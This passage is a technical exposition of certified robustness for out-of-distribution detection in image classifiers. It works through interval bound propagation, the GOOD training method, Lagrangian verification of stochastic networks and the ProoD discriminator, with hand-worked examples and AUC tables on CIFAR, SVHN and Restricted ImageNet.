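For a fixed network, the worst-case AUC cannot rise as the radius grows. Yet the CIFAR-10 column lists 21.7% at 0.01 and 49.8% at three times that radius. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained their network for the larger radius and with different outliers, but they also used a weaker attack. In the CIFAR-100 column the order reverses, and a method that looks fairly robust in one paper has no robustness in the other. An AUC under attack therefore describes a particular trained network and a particular attack, and is weak evidence about the method in general.

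HALO and RODEO were checked more thoroughly than the early methods. If gradient attacks merely fail to find a network's high scores, attacks that don't need its gradients should do more damage. For HALO on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the ordinary attack on the outliers cut the AUC from 85.7% to 67.9%, whereas images transferred from ATD cut it only to 78.3%, and Square Attack to 78.4%. Raising the number of gradient steps from 40 to 120 changed the average AUC over six outlier collections by less than a tenth of a point. In RODEO's one-class task on CIFAR-10, two stronger combined attacks gave AUCs of 69.3% and 70.5%, close to the 70.2% from 1,000 gradient steps, and an attack without gradients left the AUC at 85.6%.

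These results make hidden gradients an unlikely explanation for most of the measured robustness. Some doubt remains about HALO's exact numbers, because its gradient attack tries to increase $u$, while the detector in the main comparison thresholds a generalised entropy of the class probabilities. The two are usually correlated, but the attack may not find the highest score. Square Attack had 1,000 trials, a fifth of the number Meinke and colleagues allowed. Their own ATOM network on CIFAR-100 kept an AUC of 50.3% under every attack they tried, but they think a more sophisticated attack could well lower it further.

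## Bounding confidence around outliers with interval arithmetic

Interval bound propagation computes limits for each unit that hold at every point of the ball, and the limits on the last hidden layer cap the confidence. No attack within the ball, however strong, can push the confidence above that cap. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used interval bounds to train classifiers whose labels provably stay the same around in-distribution images. Bitterwolf and colleagues applied them around outliers instead, in a training method called GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection).

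### Passing limits through the layers

The $\ell_\infty$ ball around an input $x$ is a box, so the input bounds are $\underline{x}^{(0)}=x-\epsilon$ and $\overline{x}^{(0)}=x+\epsilon$, clipped to the valid pixel range.

Each hidden layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$, adds a vector $b$ and applies an activation function $\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Write $W_+$ for the matrix with its negative entries set to zero and $W_-$ for the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. In the notation of Meinke and colleagues, layer $l$ then has the limits

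$$\overline{x}^{(l)}=\sigma\big(W_+^{(l)}\overline{x}^{(l-1)}+W_-^{(l)}\underline{x}^{(l-1)}+b^{(l)}\big),\qquad \underline{x}^{(l)}=\sigma\big(W_+^{(l)}\underline{x}^{(l-1)}+W_-^{(l)}\overline{x}^{(l-1)}+b^{(l)}\big).$$

The ReLU function never decreases, so applying it to the limits of its input gives valid limits for its output. Valid limits for one layer then give valid limits for the next, through to the end of the network.

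Gowal and colleagues track the midpoint $\mu$ and the half-width $r$ of each interval instead. A matrix multiplication turns $\mu$ into $W\mu+b$ and $r$ into $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Bounding a whole ball this way takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes, while an attack with 500 gradient steps and five restarts takes 2,500 forward and backward passes.

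A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes is small enough to work through by hand. Let the hidden units be $h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.5)$, and let the logit difference be $f_1-f_2=2h_1-h_2$. The outlier is the point $(0.5,\,0.2)$ and the radius is 0.1.

| Quantity | Value at the outlier | Limits over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
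| $x_2$ | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| $h_1$ | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| $h_2$ | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| $f_1-f_2$ | 0.4 | −0.2 to 1.0 |

The upper limit for $h_1$ is the largest $x_1$ minus the smallest $x_2$, which is $0.6-0.1=0.5$. The upper limit for the logit difference is twice the largest $h_1$ minus the smallest $h_2$, which is $2\times0.5-0=1.0$.

### From logit differences to confidence

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $\exp f_k(x)$ gives

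$$p_k(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp\big(-(f_k(x)-f_l(x))\big)}.$$

Let $D_{kl}$ be the interval upper limit on $f_k-f_l$ over the ball, with $D_{kk}=0$. Everywhere in the ball, each term of the sum is at least $\exp(-D_{kl})$, so the probability of class $k$ cannot exceed the value with every term at that minimum. Taking the class with the highest limit gives the certificate that Bitterwolf and colleagues use:

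$$\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}\text{confidence}(z')\;\le\;\max_{k}\;\frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp(-D_{kl})}.$$

In the example, $D_{12}=1.0$ and $D_{21}=0.2$. The formula gives 0.73 for class 1 and 0.55 for class 2, so the confidence stays at or below 0.73 throughout the ball. The confidence at the outlier itself is 0.60. With ten classes, the 22.7% certificate for the chimpanzee corresponds to a lead of about 0.97 over each of the other nine logits, if all nine leads are equal.

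Subtracting the last layer's weight rows before computing bounds can give a tighter bound on the difference between two logits than bounding each logit separately. Suppose the logits are $f_1=3h_1$ and $f_2=h_1+h_2$, which again differ by $2h_1-h_2$. Bounded separately, $f_1$ is at most 1.5 and $f_2$ is at least 0.1, so the upper bound on their difference is 1.4. This bound assumes that $h_1$ is at its maximum in one logit and at its minimum in the other, which is impossible. Subtracting the rows first removes this contradiction and lowers the bound to 1.0. Gowal and colleagues introduced this step for classification, and GOOD applies it to every pair of classes.

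### Where the bound is loose

The true maximum of the logit difference in the example is 0.8, not 1.0. Both hidden units stay switched on throughout the ball, so the logit difference simplifies to $x_1-3x_2+0.5$. This is largest at $(0.6,\,0.1)$, where the confidence is 0.69. The interval calculation gave 1.0 by combining $h_1=0.5$ with $h_2=0$. No input produces both values, because $h_1$ reaches 0.5 only when $x_1=0.6$ and $h_2$ reaches 0 only when $x_1=0.4$. Each interval is exact on its own, but the calculation treats the two hidden units as independent, although they share their inputs.

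*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise for networks without activation functions. For two layers, the exact half-width of the output is $|W^{(2)}W^{(1)}|\,\epsilon$, summed over the inputs, and the interval half-width is $|W^{(2)}||W^{(1)}|\,\epsilon$. The only difference is whether one multiplies the matrices before or after taking absolute values. In the example, $x_1$ affects the logit difference by $+2$ through $h_1$ and by $-1$ through $h_2$, for a net effect of 1, but interval arithmetic adds the sizes and gets 3. The effects of $x_2$ are $-2$ and $-1$, so both calculations get 3 because the signs match. The exact half-width is therefore 0.4 and the interval half-width 0.6. The paper calls the ratio of exact to interval half-width, here two thirds, the tightness.

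In a large network with random weights, the ratio is far worse. If an input reaches an output through 100 hidden units, with effects of equal size and random sign, the effects mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 10 times the size of one effect. Interval arithmetic ignores the cancellation and gives 100 times, so the interval is about 10 times too wide. A second hidden layer of 100 units makes it roughly 100 times too wide. Mao and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear networks at the start of training, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

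With more than two classes, the certificate loses tightness in another way. It combines the limits $D_{k1},\dots,D_{kK}$ as if logit $k$ could reach its largest lead over every other logit at the same point, but each lead may peak at a different point in the ball.

### Training on the bound

Interval bounds are too loose to be useful on a network trained in the usual way. GOOD therefore lowers the bound itself during training, which both reduces the confidence around outliers and narrows the intervals.

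Minimizing the certificate directly causes numerical problems early in training, when the $D_{kl}$ are very large. Bitterwolf and colleagues use a simpler bound. Replacing every term of the sum with the smallest one gives

$$\text{confidence}\;\le\;\frac{1}{K}\exp(D),\qquad D=\max_{k,l}D_{kl}.$$

This bound can exceed 1, as in the two-class example, where it is 1.36, and it then provides no information about the confidence. But it reaches its minimum under the same condition as the tighter bound, when all logits are equal over the whole ball, so training with it still has the right goal. Certificates computed after training use the tighter formula.

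$D$ can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, especially on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The loss for a training outlier $z$ therefore damps it:

$$\ell(z;\epsilon)=\log\Big(\frac{D(z;\epsilon)^2}{2}+1\Big).$$

For small $D$ this loss is close to $D^2/2$, so training can still make fine adjustments late on. For large $D$ it grows only logarithmically, reaching about 13 at $D=1{,}000$. Its derivative with respect to $D$ never exceeds 0.71 and is only 0.002 at $D=1{,}000$. The full objective is the usual cross-entropy on in-distribution images plus a weight $\kappa$ times the average of this loss over the outliers.

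Even with the damping, training can fail if the outlier term has full strength from the start. The term then overwhelms the classification loss, and the network collapses to uniform predictions for every input and does not recover. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore start from a network trained with CEDA, a close relative of outlier exposure that minimizes the logarithm of the confidence at each outlier. During 900 epochs of training, they gradually raise the radius, which reaches its final value at epoch 204, and $\kappa$, which reaches 1 at epoch 298. At radius zero the intervals have no width, so the bound equals the real logit difference. A slow increase lets the weights adjust while the intervals are still narrow. Gowal and colleagues had found a similar schedule necessary for classification.

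Another difficulty is that some training outliers look like the in-distribution data, and requiring a low confidence bound around a picture of a dog conflicts with training the network to recognise dogs. The quantile version exempts such pictures from the worst-case loss $\ell(z;\epsilon)$. It sorts each batch of 128 outliers by this loss and applies it only to the images with the lowest values. The others get $\ell(z;0)$, which penalises high confidence at the image itself but not in the ball around it. GOOD-60, for example, applies the worst-case loss to the 76 images with the lowest values in each batch and $\ell(z;0)$ to the other 52. GOOD-100 applies the worst-case loss to every outlier, and GOOD-0 is a variant of outlier exposure without any worst-case term.

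### Results on house numbers and CIFAR-10

For both datasets, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a wide network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The training outliers were 50 million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the network usually saw each one only once. They computed a new certificate for every test outlier, so the guaranteed AUC doesn't depend on the test outliers resembling the training outliers.

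With SVHN's house numbers as the in-distribution data, CIFAR-100 as the test outliers and a radius of 0.03, Bitterwolf and colleagues report these percentages:

| Training | Accuracy | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5 | 94.9 | 11.3 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 95.5 | 100.0 | 60.2 | 0 |
| ACET | 96.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 0 |
| GOOD-20 | 95.9 | 99.8 | 78.2 | 24.4 |
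| GOOD-80 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 87.7 |
| GOOD-100 | 96.3 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 97.3 |

GOOD-100 solves this task almost completely. Its confidence averages 91.5% on house numbers and 10.7% on CIFAR-100 images, and the certified upper limit on its confidence around the CIFAR-100 images averages 16.7%. Its guaranteed AUC is above 98% against CIFAR-10 and pictures of classrooms. Smooth noise, made by blurring random pixels, is harder. GOOD-80 separates it from house numbers with a clean AUC of 96.8% but a guaranteed AUC of only 3.9%, which GOOD-100 raises to 73.5%. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that house numbers and this kind of noise have similarly smooth features.

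CIFAR-10 is much harder, even though the radius is only 0.01. The test outliers are again CIFAR-100.

| Training | Accuracy | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0 |
| GOOD-0 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 22.5 | 0 |
| GOOD-20 | 88.5 | 90.3 | 32.4 | 11.8 |
| GOOD-60 | 90.2 | 88.6 | 42.6 | 34.9 |
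| GOOD-80 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD-90 | 90.2 | 81.7 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| GOOD-100 | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

The worst-case AUC of GOOD-80 is at least 42.3%, and that of outlier exposure is at most 11.0%. GOOD-80 is therefore more robust than outlier exposure under any attack, subject to sampling error because the attacks were tested on only 1,000 images per collection. ACET cannot be ranked against either, because its 74.5% is only an upper limit. Meinke and colleagues measured 4.0% for their own ACET network, which is a reason not to rely on the higher figure.

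The two right-hand columns show how training tightens the intervals. The adversarial and guaranteed AUCs are about 21 points apart for GOOD-20 and half a point apart for GOOD-100. The worst-case AUC lies between these two values, so for GOOD-100 it is known to within half a point.

Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD-80 the best compromise for CIFAR-10, but its guaranteed AUC against CIFAR-100, though known precisely, is 42.3%, which is worse than chance. Its confidence averages 64.1% on real CIFAR-10 images, while the certified upper limit on its confidence around CIFAR-100 images averages 64.4%. The same network does better on pictures of classrooms (a guaranteed AUC of 55.2%) and slightly worse on SVHN (38.0%).

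The guarantee improves by 12 points from GOOD-80 to GOOD-100, but the clean AUC falls from 85.6% to 70.0%, well below that of an ordinary network. With SVHN as the test outliers, it falls from 94.0% to 75.5%. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this drop to the training outliers. They removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but the collection still contains many other pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. If the network cannot distinguish these from in-distribution images, it can satisfy the loss only by lowering its confidence on both. Consistent with this explanation, the average confidence on CIFAR-10 images falls from 81.0% for GOOD-0 to 64.1% for GOOD-80 and 53.1% for GOOD-95. The explanation also fits the results with SVHN as the in-distribution dataset, where the training outliers rarely resemble house numbers and the clean AUC hardly changes.

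Overlap cannot fully explain the damage, because GOOD-0 trains on the same pictures and keeps a clean AUC of 92.9%. The damage appears only when the network must also keep its confidence low throughout a ball around each picture. This may be because the fine details that help separate two similar pictures are also the ones a small perturbation can change. A cleaner collection of outliers would probably help but might not remove the conflict.

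### Why accuracy hardly suffers

GOOD-80 classifies CIFAR-10 images as accurately as the ordinary network with the same architecture. Certified classification lowers accuracy much more. On SVHN, interval training for certified labels reached 85.2% accuracy at a radius of 0.01, compared with 96.3% for GOOD-100 at a radius of 0.03.

The difference comes from where the intervals must be tight and what the network must output there. Mao and colleagues show that interval bounds are exact for every input box only if, for each input and output, all paths between them have effects of the same sign. In a two-layer linear network with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, this leaves only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the combined weight matrix free to vary, or 19 out of 100 when $d=10$. Training with interval bounds moves networks towards this condition. A certified classifier has to meet this condition, at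 least roughly, around the same images it must tell apart, which reduces its accuracy.

Around an outlier, the desired output is uniform, and a network can produce it exactly by switching units off. In the worked example, lowering the constant terms of the hidden units by 0.5 and 0.4 would keep both units at zero throughout the ball. The logit difference would then be exactly 0 and the confidence 0.5, and interval arithmetic would give these exact values. Gradient attacks work poorly in such flat regions, but the regions are ideal for certification. GOOD imposes no interval condition on in-distribution images.

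Accuracy is also insensitive to shrinking the differences between a network's logits, because it depends only on which logit is largest. GOOD-100 has the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as GOOD-80, 90.1%, but its confidence and clean AUC are lower.

### Certifying networks that were not trained for it

If loose intervals are the problem, a more precise proof might make the special training unnecessary. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, tested this on networks trained without regard to verification. Most were stochastic, either Bayesian networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value, or dropout networks, which switch off some units at random. In both cases the prediction is an average over the random draws, and the confidence to be bounded is the largest averaged class probability.

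Their method builds on Lagrangian duality, which adds a price for every mismatch between layers. In the worked example, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the values that enter the two ReLUs, and let $A$ be the box of their interval limits. For any prices $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the largest logit difference in the ball is at most

$$\max_{a\in A}\big[2\,\text{ReLU}(a_1)-\text{ReLU}(a_2)-\lambda_1a_1-\lambda_2a_2\big]+\max_{x\in B}\big[\lambda_1(x_1-x_2)+\lambda_2(x_1+x_2-0.5)\big],$$

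where $B$ is the ball around the outlier. The inequality holds because the price terms cancel whenever $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the values that some input $x$ really produces. With both prices at zero, the formula gives $1.0+0$, which is the interval bound. Prices of 1 and −0.5 give $0.5+0.4=0.9$, and prices of 2 and −1 give $0+0.8$, the exact maximum. Any choice of prices is valid, so the verifier can adjust them by gradient descent and stop at any time.

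Berrada and colleagues generalize the Lagrange multipliers from numbers to functions of a layer's values, which allows for random layers. They prove that the best functions make the bound exact. Finding those functions is intractable in general, so they use linear functions for the dropout and Bayesian networks.

For dropout networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, standard bound propagation gave a guaranteed AUC of 0. The new method raised it to between 25.6% and 29.5%, depending on network size. For a Bayesian digit classifier with letters as the outliers, the new method raised the guaranteed AUC from 55.4% to 65.0% at a radius of 0.01, and from 18.9% to 36.1% at 0.05.

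The CIFAR-10 figures are for a radius of 0.001, a tenth of the one GOOD uses. Neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart, so an attacker who can submit only such files could not change any pixel value within that radius. Even at this radius, the largest dropout network had an adversarial AUC of 67.4% and a guaranteed AUC of 29.5%, so its worst-case AUC could be anywhere in that 38-point range. Verification is also slow. For the largest network, computing the initial bounds and then adjusting the Lagrange multipliers took about seven minutes per image on one or two processor cores.

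Berrada and colleagues also considered a weaker adversary, who chooses a noise distribution instead of a particular perturbation. The noise stays within 0.04 of each pixel value, is independent between pixels and averages to zero, and the certificate bounds the average confidence under any such noise. For a digit classifier trained with CEDA, a baseline that used only the 0.04 limit gave a guaranteed AUC of 5.4%. Lagrange multipliers with an exponential term, which can account for the shape of the noise distribution, raised it to 23.2%.

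Meinke and colleagues cite *Make Sure You're Unsure* for guarantees on ACET models, but its experiments do not include any. The closest is the CEDA network, which is trained like ACET but without the attack. Their broader judgement that training on interval bounds gives much better guarantees than verifying after training fits the results. GOOD-80 has a guaranteed AUC of 42.3% at ten times the radius, although the networks differ too much for an exact comparison.

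### Depth and the number of classes

GOOD preserves the accuracy of its own architecture, but that accuracy is only about 90% on CIFAR-10, roughly five points below the 95.0% that Meinke and colleagues got from an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. They report that the interval bounds become too loose in deeper networks, and that GOOD's shallow network is so wide that it needs more memory than a ResNet-50.

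Mao and colleagues' analysis explains why adding layers does not solve this. Each extra layer multiplies the slack at the start of training, which training then has to remove by restricting the weights. In their experiments with certified classifiers, making networks wider improved certified accuracy, but making them deeper did not. Training on tighter bounds instead has usually led to worse certified accuracy, because tighter bounds make the optimization harder.

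By 2023 the best certified classifiers were trained with a combination of interval bounds and adversarial attacks. Some methods propagate only a small box around an adversarial point, while others use intervals for the early layers and an attack for the rest, or add the interval and adversarial losses together. The resulting loss is not an upper bound on the worst case, so a more precise verifier has to prove robustness after training, but the weights are less restricted and accuracy is higher. These methods certify labels around in-distribution images. The same combination could in principle let GOOD use deeper networks, because a certificate for an outlier is valid however the network was trained. How much it would help is uncertain, since GOOD loses little accuracy to the interval loss and much more to its architecture.

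A large number of classes is a separate obstacle. Certifying a classifier with $K$ classes takes $K-1$ bounds per image, because the correct logit is compared with each of the others. An outlier has no correct class, so GOOD has to bound the difference between every ordered pair of logits. That takes $K(K-1)$ bounds, which is 90 for ten classes, 9,900 for a hundred and 999,000 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. The number of cases in the last step of Berrada and colleagues' method grows even faster, because the step checks every combination of logits at their lower limit, at their upper limit or in between. There are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations for ten classes and about $5\times10^{47}$ for a hundred.

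Even the easier problem of certifying labels has produced weak results when there are many classes. Gowal and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and could certify the correct label for only about 6% of test images at a radius of 1/255. Meinke and colleagues moved the certificate from the classifier to a separate discriminator because deciding whether an input belongs to the task requires only one output and one bound, however many classes there are.

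## A separate certified discriminator beside the classifier

Meinke and colleagues call their two-network method ProoD (Provable out-of-Distribution detector). An ordinary deep classifier assigns the classes. A small discriminator, the only network that needs interval bounds, estimates whether the input belongs to the task.

### Mixing the classifier's answer with a uniform one

Write $q(x)$ for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is in-distribution, and $c_k(x)$ for the classifier's probability of class $k$. If $x$ is an outlier, it carries no information about the class, so ProoD gives every class a probability of $1/K$ in that case. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

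$$p_k(x)=q(x)\,c_k(x)+\big(1-q(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}.$$

The confidence is the largest $p_k(x)$, and the detector thresholds it as before. For a given input, $p_k$ rises with $c_k$, so the mixture keeps the classifier's ranking of the classes. Adding a discriminator to an already trained classifier therefore leaves its accuracy unchanged.

Now let an attacker move an outlier $z$ anywhere in its ball. At worst the classifier becomes completely certain of some class, and its probability for that class is 1. Putting 1 in place of $c_k$ gives

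$$\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}p_k(z')\;\le\;\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}\Big[q(z')+\frac{1-q(z')}{K}\Big]=\frac{K-1}{K}\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}q(z')+\frac{1}{K}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the classifier, so the classifier needs no certification and can be as deep as the task requires. Suppose there are ten classes and interval bounds show that $q$ is at most 0.30 throughout the ball. The confidence then cannot exceed $0.9\times0.30+0.1=0.37$, even if the attacker fully controls the classifier's output.

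ProoD also trains the classifier with outlier exposure, which makes detection work when there is no attack. The classifier's probabilities on an unaltered outlier are already close to uniform, and mixing them with a uniform distribution keeps them close to uniform, whatever the discriminator's estimate. The discriminator matters when an attack has made the classifier confident on an outlier.

### Training the two networks

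The discriminator has a single output $g(x)$, with $q(x)=1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$. Let $\overline{g}(z)$ be the interval upper bound on $g$ over the ball around a training outlier $z$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\,\sim\,\text{in}}\big[\log(1+e^{-g(x)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z\,\sim\,\text{out}}\big[\log(1+e^{\overline{g}(z)})\big].$$

The left-hand term is $-\log q(x)$ at the unperturbed in-distribution image. The right-hand term is $-\log(1-q)$, with $q$ at its certified maximum around the outlier. If that maximum is 0.30, the outlier contributes $-\log 0.70\approx0.36$ to the loss, even if $q$ is far lower on the unperturbed outlier. The loss is asymmetric because ProoD, like GOOD, is designed to be robust only around outliers.

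Meinke and colleagues gradually increase the radius and the weight of the outlier term, as GOOD does. They found training very stable, whereas GOOD's training sometimes fails. They also constrain the weights of the last layer to be negative to support a separate guarantee about inputs far from all training data.

For CIFAR, the discriminator has five layers and takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for GOOD's network. Ten variants with five to eight layers and different widths showed no relation between size and guaranteed AUC. Larger discriminators may have nothing more to learn from these data, or looser interval bounds may cancel their gains, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

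Once the discriminator is trained, its weights stay fixed, and the classifier trains with the outlier exposure loss applied to the mixed probabilities $p_k$ instead of its own $c_k$. Meinke and colleagues call this semi-joint training. Where $q$ is near zero on a training outlier, the mixture is already close to uniform and the classifier needs little correction, so the loss concentrates on outliers that the discriminator misses.

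Semi-joint training gave a higher guaranteed AUC than training the classifier entirely separately. For a CIFAR-10 model tested against CIFAR-100 outliers, the guaranteed AUC was 46.1% with semi-joint training and 44.7% with separate training. The difference was larger with photographs of animals as the in-distribution data and flowers as the outliers, where semi-joint training reached 57.5% and separate training 50.1%. The certified caps depend only on the discriminator and are the same in both versions, so the gain must come from higher confidence on in-distribution images. Separate training is still useful for a system already in service, because it adds a certificate without retraining the classifier.

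### The bias shift

Giving both terms of the discriminator's loss equal weight amounts to assuming that a worst-case outlier is as likely as an in-distribution input. This makes $q$ rather low even on many in-distribution images, which also lowers the confidence on them. Adding a constant $\Delta$ to the discriminator's output after training corrects this.

For a perfect discriminator, $e^{g(x)}$ is the odds that $x$ is in-distribution:

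$$e^{g(x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{in})\,p(\text{in})}{p(x\mid\text{out})\,p(\text{out})}.$$

Adding $\Delta$ to $g$ multiplies these odds by $e^{\Delta}$, as if in-distribution inputs had become $e^{\Delta}$ times more common relative to outliers. For example, $\Delta = 3$ changes the assumed ratio from 1:1 to about 20:1.

The same shift raises the caps. A bound of 0.30 on $q$ corresponds to odds of about 0.43. Multiplying the odds by 20.1 gives about 8.6, which raises the bound on $q$ to about 0.90 and the cap on the confidence from 0.37 to about 0.91.

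This example, with invented numbers, illustrates the effect on detection for two pictures of dogs and one outlier. The classifier assigns equal confidence to both dog pictures, but the discriminator identifies only one as in-distribution.

| Input | $q$ before shift | Classifier's confidence | Final confidence, no shift | Final confidence, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with high $q$ | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
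| Dog with low $q$ | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Outlier, unaltered | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Outlier, certified cap | 0.30 | up to 1 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

Without the shift, the dog with high $q$ scores above both the unaltered outlier and its cap, and the other dog scores below both, so the clean AUC and the guaranteed AUC are both 50%. After the shift, both dogs score above the unaltered outlier, so the clean AUC is 100%. Neither reaches 0.91, so the guaranteed AUC is 0%.

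The shift doesn't change how the discriminator ranks inputs, but it pushes most values of $q$ close to 1, so the final confidence depends mainly on the classifier. This improves detection on unaltered inputs, where the classifier is much better than the discriminator, but weakens the guarantee. The cap on confidence is calculated for a fully certain classifier, and an in-distribution image now needs a very high confidence to exceed it.

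Meinke and colleagues trained a classifier for each integer shift $\Delta$ from 0 to 6 and measured its clean and guaranteed AUC on held-out images from the training outlier set. Among the shifts with a higher clean AUC than outlier exposure, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. If no shift did better, they chose the one with the highest clean AUC. They did not learn $\Delta$ during training because a large $\Delta$ raises confidence on in-distribution images and so lowers the loss. Training would therefore increase $\Delta$ and turn the model into an ordinary outlier exposure network with no guarantee.

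### Results at radius 0.01

The CIFAR models use a ResNet-18 classifier and training outliers from OpenImages. Restricted ImageNet consists of full-size photographs of nine types of animals. The model for it uses a ResNet-50 classifier and training outliers from the rest of ImageNet. The rule selected a shift of 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet. All figures are AUCs in percent.

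| In-distribution data | Test outliers | Outlier exposure, clean | ProoD, clean | ProoD, guaranteed | ProoD, adversarial | Discriminator alone, clean | Discriminator alone, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 46.1 | 46.8 | 62.9 | 57.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.3 | 98.3 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 72.6 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 58.3 | 59.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 |
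| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4 | 76.6 | 17.3 | 17.4 | 56.1 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 92.3 | 91.5 | 19.7 | 19.8 | 61.0 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 23.1 | 70.4 | 66.9 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9 | 96.9 | 57.5 | 58.0 | 81.5 | 76.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.7 | 99.8 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 99.9 | 99.9 | 65.7 | 66.2 | 90.7 | 86.9 |

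The results on Restricted ImageNet are better than those on CIFAR. As far as Meinke and colleagues knew, the Restricted ImageNet results were the first worst-case guarantees for outliers at high resolution. Flowers are the hardest of the three collections, probably because many pictures of insects also show flowers.

GOOD, retrained with the same outliers, had almost the same guaranteed AUC as ProoD for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (47.1% for GOOD-80), but its clean AUC was 76.7% and its accuracy only 87.4%. On CIFAR-100, GOOD's training code produced classifiers with less than 25% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ProoD's proven lower bound on AUC is higher than the AUC of the retrained ACET and ATOM networks under attack for all three datasets in the table, so a stronger attack could not reverse the ordering. On CIFAR-100, ATOM did better under attack than ProoD, but it classified only 68.3% of images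 correctly, nine points fewer than ProoD.

The guaranteed and adversarial AUCs differ by at most 1.4 points in every row of the table, so the worst-case AUC is known almost exactly. The cap is pessimistic because it combines the highest possible $q$ with a fully certain classifier, but the small gap means that the attacks usually found inputs where both nearly hold. The classifier therefore adds almost nothing to the defense under attack, and a more precise proof could raise the guarantee by no more than the gap.

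The gap is much larger when the classifier is itself adversarially robust. Meinke and colleagues combined their discriminator with an existing CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks on its labels. Against CIFAR-100, the adversarial AUC was 75.6% but the guaranteed AUC was only 14.3%. The cap does not account for the classifier's robustness, so nobody knows how much of the 61-point difference is real robustness. Even the ordinary ProoD model has a similar gap on uniform noise, with an adversarial AUC of 94.7% and a guaranteed AUC of 35.0%. Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack might close part of that gap.

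### Guarantees below 50%

A guaranteed AUC of 17.3% for CIFAR-100 is higher than the AUC of outlier exposure, which falls to 0.2% on the same task under attack. But a random score that ignores the input would have a worst-case AUC of 50%, because an attacker cannot influence it. A guarantee below 50% therefore does not rule out detection worse than chance. On CIFAR-100, detection under attack is worse than chance, with AUCs between 17.4% and 23.1%. It is also slightly worse than chance for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

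Much of the weakness on CIFAR-100 comes from the shift of 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. A bound of 0.30 on $q$ then becomes a confidence cap of about 0.985. A classifier that gets almost a quarter of its test images wrong is rarely that confident, so few images exceed the cap.

A smaller shift gives a better guarantee but somewhat worse clean detection. When 80 Million Tiny Images supplied the training outliers, the rule selected a shift of 1 for CIFAR-100. The guaranteed AUC was 33.9% against SVHN and 23.1% against CIFAR-10. The clean AUC against CIFAR-10 was 80.5%, compared with 83.9% for outlier exposure with the same training outliers. The training outliers changed along with the shift, so the smaller shift may not account for all of the change in results.

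### Whether the guarantee is almost free

ProoD's classification accuracy supports the "(almost) for free" in the paper's title. It classifies 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, 77.2% of CIFAR-100 and 97.3% of Restricted ImageNet, all within 0.2 points of outlier exposure. Clean detection also holds up well. The largest loss in the table is 1.3 points, although it reaches 3.4 in the comparison with 80 Million Tiny Images. Over five training runs on CIFAR-10, also with Tiny Images, the clean AUC against CIFAR-100 averaged 96.0% for ProoD and 96.1% for outlier exposure. ProoD's guaranteed AUC averaged 42.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

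The CIFAR discriminator took about 16 hours to train on a single graphics card, compared with a little over four for the classifier, although Meinke and colleagues say a tenth of the 1,000 epochs would have been enough.

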